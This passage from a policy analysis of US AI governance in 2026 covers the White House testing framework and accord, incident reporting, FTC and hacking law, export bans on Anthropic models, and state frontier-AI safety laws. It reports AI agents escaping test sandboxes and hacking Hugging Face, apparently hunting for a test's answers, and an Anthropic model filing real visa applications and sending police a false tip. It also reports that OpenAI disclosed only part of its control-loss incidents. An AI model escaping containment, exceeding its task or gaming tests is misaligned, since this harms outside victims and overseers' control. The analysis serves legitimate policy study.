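On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It planned to discuss the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organizations. Both had also complained that the government's safety reviews were inconsistent, which suggests they wanted a clearer procedure, not just less government.

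Cloud Watch, a Japanese trade site, reported in August that the review excludes models with openly downloadable weights, and called this exclusion strange. If the report is correct, the review misses the models for which a check before release matters most, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas it can withdraw or repair one that runs on its own servers.

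Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Their request is in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The organizations ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that normally campaigns against regulation. They accept that some details may have to stay secret, but object that the government could gain the power to restrict a model without the public knowing the standards. They also object that rules shown only to the largest companies could help them shut out smaller rivals, and argue that Congress can't sensibly write its own rules without seeing the ones already in use.

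These are strong objections. Secrecy makes sense for newly discovered software flaws and for the test questions, since developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen. It is much harder to justify for the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and what the government may do with the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished the day after the letter.

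It isn't clear how many agreements there are. CyberScoop wrote on September 22 that the June scheme was out of date and that the administration had struck "another, non-public agreement" with OpenAI, Anthropic and others on testing before release. The coalition letter treats the unpublished framework as part of the June order, so that framework and the agreement CyberScoop described may be the same document. In October the White House also mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs. Without the texts, outsiders can't tell whether a company is complying or what happens if it doesn't.

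The administration has also tried to influence foreign testing of American models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until American officials had reviewed them. The reason given was that "they're American companies".

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

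On September 29, after a summer of AI hacking incidents, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Microsoft, which the White House had invited to the canceled signing in May, did not sign.

The central promise in the White House's safety agreement with major AI developers is "four layers of controls and auditing", as quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), the companies agreed to keep internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They also agreed to give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into other computer systems. Outside evaluators will assess the companies,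 and an independent committee of each board will review internal reports on how well the controls are working.

These commitments are sensible, and they cover the models' general behavior as well as cybersecurity. They resemble what a regulator might ask for, but the descriptions of the accord give only broad requirements. A regulator would also have to specify how often the audits take place, who counts as independent and whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

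Trump compared his "morally binding" accord to a constitution, but the White House announced no way of enforcing it and by November still had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The accord could still have legal consequences. If a company publicly promised outside audits and then skipped them, a consumer protection agency could argue that it had deceived its customers. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to bring such a case.

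The participants disagreed about what they had signed. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if that largely settled the matter. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei each called the accord a start, and its text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, staff had identified the problem but could not make the company act on it. The accord addresses this weakness but relies on the same executives to correct it.

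### A reporting duty without a statute

Ten days later the administration went further. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder.

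The leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force responded on October 9 with a statement to all AI companies, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The leaders wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this is "not optional". The statement doesn't define an incident, cite a statute, specify a penalty or give a deadline more exact than "immediately".

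Legally, the reporting mandate is closer to a strongly worded request, because a statement from a task force has even less legal weight than an executive order. A developer would still be unwise to ignore it, because one of the task force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission and another, Emil Michael, is a senior official at the Pentagon, which buys the companies' products.

At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, according to Hoefer, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Within a week the administration had described incident reporting both as an obligation and as good practice. In November its task force advised agencies to be more lenient with companies that report voluntarily, which suggests that reporting was not already compulsory.

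### From CAISI to CAISSI

A small center within the Commerce Department does much of the technical work in any testing scheme. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The center kept testing models, and in early 2026 the department announced agreements with leading labs to examine their models before release.

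On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. By October 12 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Who directs the center's staff matters more than its new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

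The Associated Press then said that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The November 8 story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. The basic claim is probably right, since The Information got a similar account from a White House official, but nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result.

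Critics fear that being closer to the president could lead the center to, for example, soften a finding that would embarrass a favored company. Others think it might bring the center more influence and money. The center would benefit from both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It hired and lost a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more support.

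The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This makes the center's independence harder to judge, because outside researchers can't check its methods and results for signs of political influence. They have to trust what the White House, the company or anonymous officials say.

### Does "deregulatory" fit?

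"Hands-off" describes the administration's approach to formal law, but not how much influence it wants over AI companies. Trump canceled the federal reporting requirement for frontier developers, did not replace it by statute or regulation, and stated in writing that he was not creating a licensing requirement. Officials have also delayed model releases, restricted who may use or test a model, and set terms for the political content of the models that agencies buy.

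Just Security's essay goes further and treats the June order as part of a wider pattern it calls the "Chokepoint State", in which the administration governs by controlling access to things companies need, rewarding allies and punishing enemies. Leading companies may accept the arrangement because it protects their position. This view has some support. The law firm A&O Shearman advised clients to approach agencies "proactively" if they wanted to become trusted partners, which is sensible because the order contains no criteria for choosing them. But the essay describes what an ambitious use of the order would allow, and concedes that the order may have no effect. It doesn't show that officials have used the testing scheme to favor anyone.

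The Biden administration also relied on voluntary promises from the leading AI companies, but it combined them with a published reporting duty. A company that thought the duty went too far could comment on the draft rule and later challenge the final one in court. When the White House makes a request by phone, a company that objects has no draft to comment on and usually no decision that a judge could review. It can refuse the request, but a company with large federal contracts may not feel free to do so.

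The administration objects to new rules mainly because they slow companies down, but waiting for the government's permission also slows a company down, even when no law requires it. The informal approach spares small developers any paperwork. But a future president who thought AI was far more dangerous than Trump does could use the same methods, with few published limits.

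## Which existing powers apply to AI companies, and what do they leave out?

The administration has used legal powers as well as informal pressure on AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to make Anthropic take two models offline, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since demanded documents and testimony from AI companies under a 1914 statute. Trump is right that the government already has a lot of power over these companies. But the powers that can stop a model before it does damage come mostly from national security and purchasing law, which sets no standard for model safety. Laws meant to protect the public have clearer standards but mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

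### The FTC and deceptive or unfair practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It applies to AI companies as it does to almost any other business.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something that would probably affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Under the test Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

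If a developer falsely promises that it tests dangerous models only in sealed environments, the FTC could bring a deception case before anybody is hurt. But it might struggle to show that the promise was material, because someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework may not care how the company tests unreleased models. A developer can also reduce its legal risk by promising very little. The FTC would then have to rely on unfairness, and it is hard to prove that a danger nobody has seen before is "likely" to cause substantial injury.

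Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so an injured person can't sue under it. The agency can order a company to stop, or ask a federal court for an injunction if the company is breaking the law or about to. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation. For decades it instead asked courts to make companies pay back what they had gained, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision it had been using allows only injunctions. The FTC can still get refunds for consumers in some cases, through a slower process.

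The large penalties come when a company violates an earlier order. Facebook agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated that order. Such orders often last 20 years and can require outside audits, so an order against an AI developer could look much like a regulation written for one company. But it would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data security program, because the order didn't explain what the company had to do. An order to be reasonably careful with AI agents could fail for the same reason.

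The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on September 30, 2026, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents, as Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Presumably the FTC wants the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

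On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the FTC didn't name them, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had warned them that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, and that the government would probably keep giving it more than its share of scrutiny. Curi thinks the new demands appear to confirm the warning about scrutiny, but that seems premature because OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena and the FTC has said that more organizations will get one.

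The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue, so they don't establish that either company did anything wrong. They have an advantage over the White House's voluntary arrangements because a court can order a company to comply.

States have their own versions of section 5, and many allow fines for a first violation. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under these laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

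### Hacking law when nobody gave the order

Blanche says plenty of criminal laws can apply to AI. The most relevant to the incidents of 2026 is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. The act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Intentionally damaging a computer by sending it harmful code or commands is a more serious offense. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so prosecutors can sometimes act before an attack succeeds.

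The act works well against a person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank, because the agent is then a tool and the person's intent is obvious. It works badly when an agent breaks in without being told to, because prosecutors can't charge software and have to find the necessary intent in a person or company. Courts normally hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit as part of their jobs, but if no employee wanted the break-in or knew about it, there may be no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

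Careless access isn't enough under the act. One offense requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. A prosecutor might instead try to prove willful blindness, which means that someone strongly suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. An executive who knew that agents had escaped from earlier tests, and who turned off the alerts to avoid hearing about the next escape, could be in serious trouble, but one who merely failed to set up good alerts probably wouldn't be.

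Victims can also sue under the act, but they too have to show intentional access, and they generally must have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Congress barred suits under the act over negligent software design, which would often be the most natural complaint about an accident with an AI agent.

The Justice Department took much the same view in a nine-page memo on December 3, 2026. Prosecutors wrote that the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI and that unplanned AI behavior does not by itself create criminal liability (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). They will look for willful participation or willful blindness, as in any other industry. The memo creates no new duties and requires no particular testing method.

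The memo still gives companies a reason to prepare. The Department of Justice (2026) describes it as guidance for evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, and a good program can help persuade prosecutors not to bring charges. Smalley reports that companies should be ready to explain what their AI is allowed to do, how they track its risks and how managers learn about incidents. Prosecutors may give credit to a program that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company caught the problem early and reported it. Instructing an AI to "follow the law" isn't enough. The memo also cites the White House accord of September, so the accord's vague promises about internal controls may now have some influence on charging decisions.

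The advice is sensible, but it matters most to a company that could face charges. If nobody intended a break-in or deliberately ignored it, the company has little to fear from a prosecutor and gains little from credit for a good compliance program. The memo therefore leaves most accidents to other areas of law.

### Negligence and product liability

Bessent relies on liability, and most of the relevant law is state law. To win a negligence case, an injured person has to show that a company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*, that is, if

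*B* < *P* × *L*

For instance, suppose a developer could prevent an intrusion by spending $1 million on better monitoring. The intrusion has a 2 percent chance of happening and would do $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $2 million, so the developer should pay for the monitoring.

Hardly anyone knows *P*, the probability of harm, for a new kind of model, so a developer can argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agents did. That argument gets weaker with every public incident. Negligence law should therefore become more useful as accidents accumulate, but the early victims have the hardest cases.

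Product liability law covers defective products, including those with a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. In some cases the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and haven't settled how far they apply to software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. But product liability generally applies to products a company has sold or distributed, so it fits poorly when a model does damage while its developer is still testing it.

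Courts in these cases also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage. A company that has to pay engineers to fix problems caused by somebody else's AI agent might be denied damages under the same rule.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed strengthening liability by having courts treat some AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then have to pay for accidents even if they had been careful. This would help victims who can't prove carelessness because they can't find out what went on inside a company. But victims still wouldn't be fully compensated if the damage was more than the company could pay.

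A court can order a company to stop doing something before it has hurt anyone. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop them from developing advanced systems that the groups allege spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Plaintiffs normally have to show that they themselves face serious, imminent harm, which is hard to do when experts disagree widely about how likely the harm is.

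### The export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most forceful use of existing law came on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

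R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that Anthropic had switched off both models for every user worldwide by midnight. The company presumably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* cites a provision of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no draft to comment on. A willful violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

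Egan (2026) wrote in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that three days after the letter, the government still hadn't published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic said officials were worried about jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

It is doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Export law usually controls the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge. A foreign customer who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but not the model's weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the letter an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted mere usage.

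Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible, though he considers the facts murky. He has suggested that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make something that export rules already restrict. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't mention particular answers. It adds that, according to the Commerce Department, potential access to information is not the same as releasing it. The objection seems right about Lutnick's letter, but a more carefully drafted one might avoid the problem.

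Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, after a review in which Anthropic worked with the government (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). This left the legal question open. Anthropic would have struggled in court anyway, because Congress exempted decisions under the act from most ordinary judicial review.

The government can use its export power to stop a released model within hours, without a new law, but that power is a poor substitute for a safety rule. It concerns foreigners, so it doesn't obviously apply to an American who uses a model to attack other Americans. American customers lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't easily separate them from everyone else. The rules also generally exempt software that anyone can freely download, so they are weakest against models with openly published weights. R Street Institute,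 a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods.

The letter's timing was awkward for the administration because Trump had promised, in the order he signed ten days earlier, that its testing provisions gave no authority for mandatory licensing. Lutnick didn't break that promise, because he used a different law, but Anthropic still needed a license before some of its own employees could use its models.

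### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept government contracts needed for national defense and put them ahead of its other work. It also lets the government demand information from companies about the industries that national defense depends on. A person who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

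Biden's reporting duty relied on the government's existing power to demand information, which could apply before any harm occurs. Trump says the government already has the tools it needs, and he could count this power among them, but he canceled the reporting duty and his administration has chosen not to use the power that way.

The act has limits even for a president who wants to use it. No court has decided whether the act can support a permanent reporting system for AI safety. The contracting power helps the government get products faster and isn't designed to make a company hold back a dangerous one.

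### Purchasing power and the Pentagon's label

No company has a right to a federal contract, so agencies can set conditions before they buy. They can also label a company a supply chain risk, which keeps its products out of other contractors' government work.

The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in February 2026, during a dispute over the terms of a $200 million contract the company had signed the previous July. When Amodei refused to give way, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

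The Pentagon had made two supply chain risk designations with different legal bases, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

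The two rulings can both stand because they concern different legal provisions. In practice, the outcome favors the Pentagon, because one valid label is enough for it to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Anthropic can still sell to everyone else, and said it was considering further review.

CP24 mentions the label and the temporary ban in explaining Trump's September remark that he had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. The label is a strange example of safety enforcement, because Anthropic wanted more limits on its models than the government did. An agency can use its purchasing power to demand careful testing or, just as easily, fewer restrictions. That power gives it no leverage over a developer that doesn't want government business.

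### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these powers because there was a clear victim and OpenAI acknowledges that its models were responsible. OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customer datasets.

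The obstacle for federal prosecutors is proving intent. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Prosecutors might be able to argue willful blindness if employees saw the signs and chose to carry on, but the hacking law doesn't punish a company for carelessly missing them.

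Hugging Face could sue for negligence, arguing that a company testing hacking abilities has to take care not to harm other people on the internet. It could also argue that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, since by its own account OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If the main loss was staff time spent investigating and repairing, OpenAI might reply that the law doesn't compensate purely financial losses. Customers whose data the agents reached would have weaker claims unless they could show that this harmed them. A private case can also end in a confidential settlement, from which the public would learn nothing.

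The FTC could ask whether OpenAI misled its customers about how safely it tests models, and it has already demanded the kinds of documents that would help answer that question.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, sent OpenAI a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The suit relies on two general state laws that predate modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

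California's main claim, in Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable, deliberately left out safeguards it uses in released models, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It argues that OpenAI thereby broke its own policies and misled the public, having given assurances that testing was strictly controlled. Bonta also describes later discoveries, including attacks on foreign government databases that held health information and a breach of critical systems at OpenAI.

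No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical reports.

The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total for both defendants combined would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, largely by counting the many misleading communications it had sent about its pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up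 profits from the alleged violations.

A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. Unusually, public nuisance law lets a judge order a company to remove a continuing danger without waiting for the next injury. Such an order would in effect be a preventive rule for one developer. But the judge would have to understand the technology well enough to write a workable order, and the case could take years. Meanwhile, OpenAI's competitors could keep testing as before. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is reasonable, and it also supports a rule that covers every major lab.

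The investigation also uncovered information that wasn't public. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The California Attorney General says that even this information was difficult to get, and that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with already public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

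The administration can fairly cite the case as evidence that general laws work on AI companies. But Bonta sued under a state law, almost four months after the attack, and he opened his investigation only after a public scandal. A near miss inside a laboratory, with no outside victim to raise the alarm, might never have led to a subpoena.

### What existing law covers

The table covers only laws that were not written for AI, so it leaves out the state safety laws.

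| Risk | When existing law applies | Who can act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to commit fraud or hack a computer | Before harm, if prosecutors can prove an attempt or conspiracy; otherwise after | Justice Department, state prosecutors | They have to find out in time |
| A developer lies to customers about safety | Before harm | FTC, state attorneys general | The FTC generally can't fine a first violation, and the lie must be material |
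| Foreigners get access to a dangerous model | Before harm | Commerce Department | It is unclear whether using a model counts as an export, and the rules generally exempt freely available software |
| A government agency uses an unsafe model | Before harm | The agency buying it | The agency controls only its own purchases and its contractors' work |
| A released chatbot injures a user | Mostly after harm | The user or family, FTC, state attorneys general | Courts haven't settled when software counts as a product |
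| An agent breaks into another company's computers during testing | Mostly after harm | The victim, FTC, state attorneys general | Criminal law requires intent, and negligence law may not cover financial losses |
| An accident costs more than the developer can pay | After harm, and only in part | Victims | Nobody covers the rest of the loss |
| A developer releases a powerful model in the US without testing it, and makes no false promises | Usually not at all before harm | Nobody has a clear general power | No general federal duty to test |
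| A developer finds a dangerous ability or has a near miss and keeps quiet | Usually not at all, unless an agency already knows enough to ask | The FTC or a state attorney general, by subpoena | No general federal duty to report |

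## What do the state safety laws require, and where do they clash with the federal position?

Existing law generally doesn't require developers to test a powerful model before releasing it, or to tell anyone about a near miss. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that fills part of this gap for the largest developers, and the three laws share most of their wording. They require a developer to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. None of them sets a minimum level of safety for a model or lets a state block a release.

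California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 only California's is in force.

### What the three laws have in common

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York and Illinois copied both thresholds.

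A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns too little to count as large must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. But the main penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the states have few ways to enforce those duties against smaller ones. The computing threshold also misses dangerous models trained with less computation. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in the bill and told a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

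All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
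- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that contributes to the death of one user is therefore outside these laws, however badly its developer behaved.

A company's main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a safety plan covering ten topics. The company must explain how it decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe and how it reduces the danger. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages models that only its own staff use. If it materially changes the plan, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

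SB 53 requires a developer's plan to describe its approach to each topic but doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The developer can write a strict plan or a lax one, and the state then holds it to whatever it wrote. Unfortunately, a careful company takes on more legal risk than a careless one, because a detailed promise is easier to break. The main thing discouraging companies from writing weak plans is the prospect of embarrassment. However, this approach meant legislators didn't have to guess which safety methods would still make sense in three years.

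A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Even if the results are alarming, it can release the model if it reports them truthfully and its own framework allows the release.

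The laws also cover unreleased models. About every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that their developers were still testing.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Others, such as an engineer on another team, would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it a monthly update. In California, an employee who sues has to show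 that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

### Where New York and Illinois go further

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plan and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
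| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
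| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

These penalties are small for large developers. By definition, a large developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was much stronger. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendments replaced most of the text with California's and removed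 the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state. The developer must also pay a share of the new office's costs. The statement covers only matters such as the company's addresses, major owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a license, but the office cannot turn a company away because its model is dangerous. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

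The new office can also write regulations and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so New York's rules could diverge from California's without another vote in the legislature.

Illinois became the first state to require audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

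The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore pass a company that followed a poor plan. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. Still, the auditor has to assess whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. An outsider assessing this at OpenAI might have noticed that executives were reportedly dismissing safety warnings.

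### The Massachusetts proposal

The Massachusetts Senate wants outsiders to examine AI models directly. An audit of a safety plan doesn't reveal how dangerous a model is. On July 24, 2026, the Senate attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

*Senate No. 3224* (2026), a Massachusetts Senate amendment to the bill, would require large developers to hire outside evaluators at least once every 120 days to assess each type of catastrophic risk. The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and judge how far those models could automate AI research. They would also state any disagreement with the developer's own risk report, which the developer would have to update every 180 days. The evaluators would publish their findings, with limited redactions,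 within 30 days of giving them to the developer.

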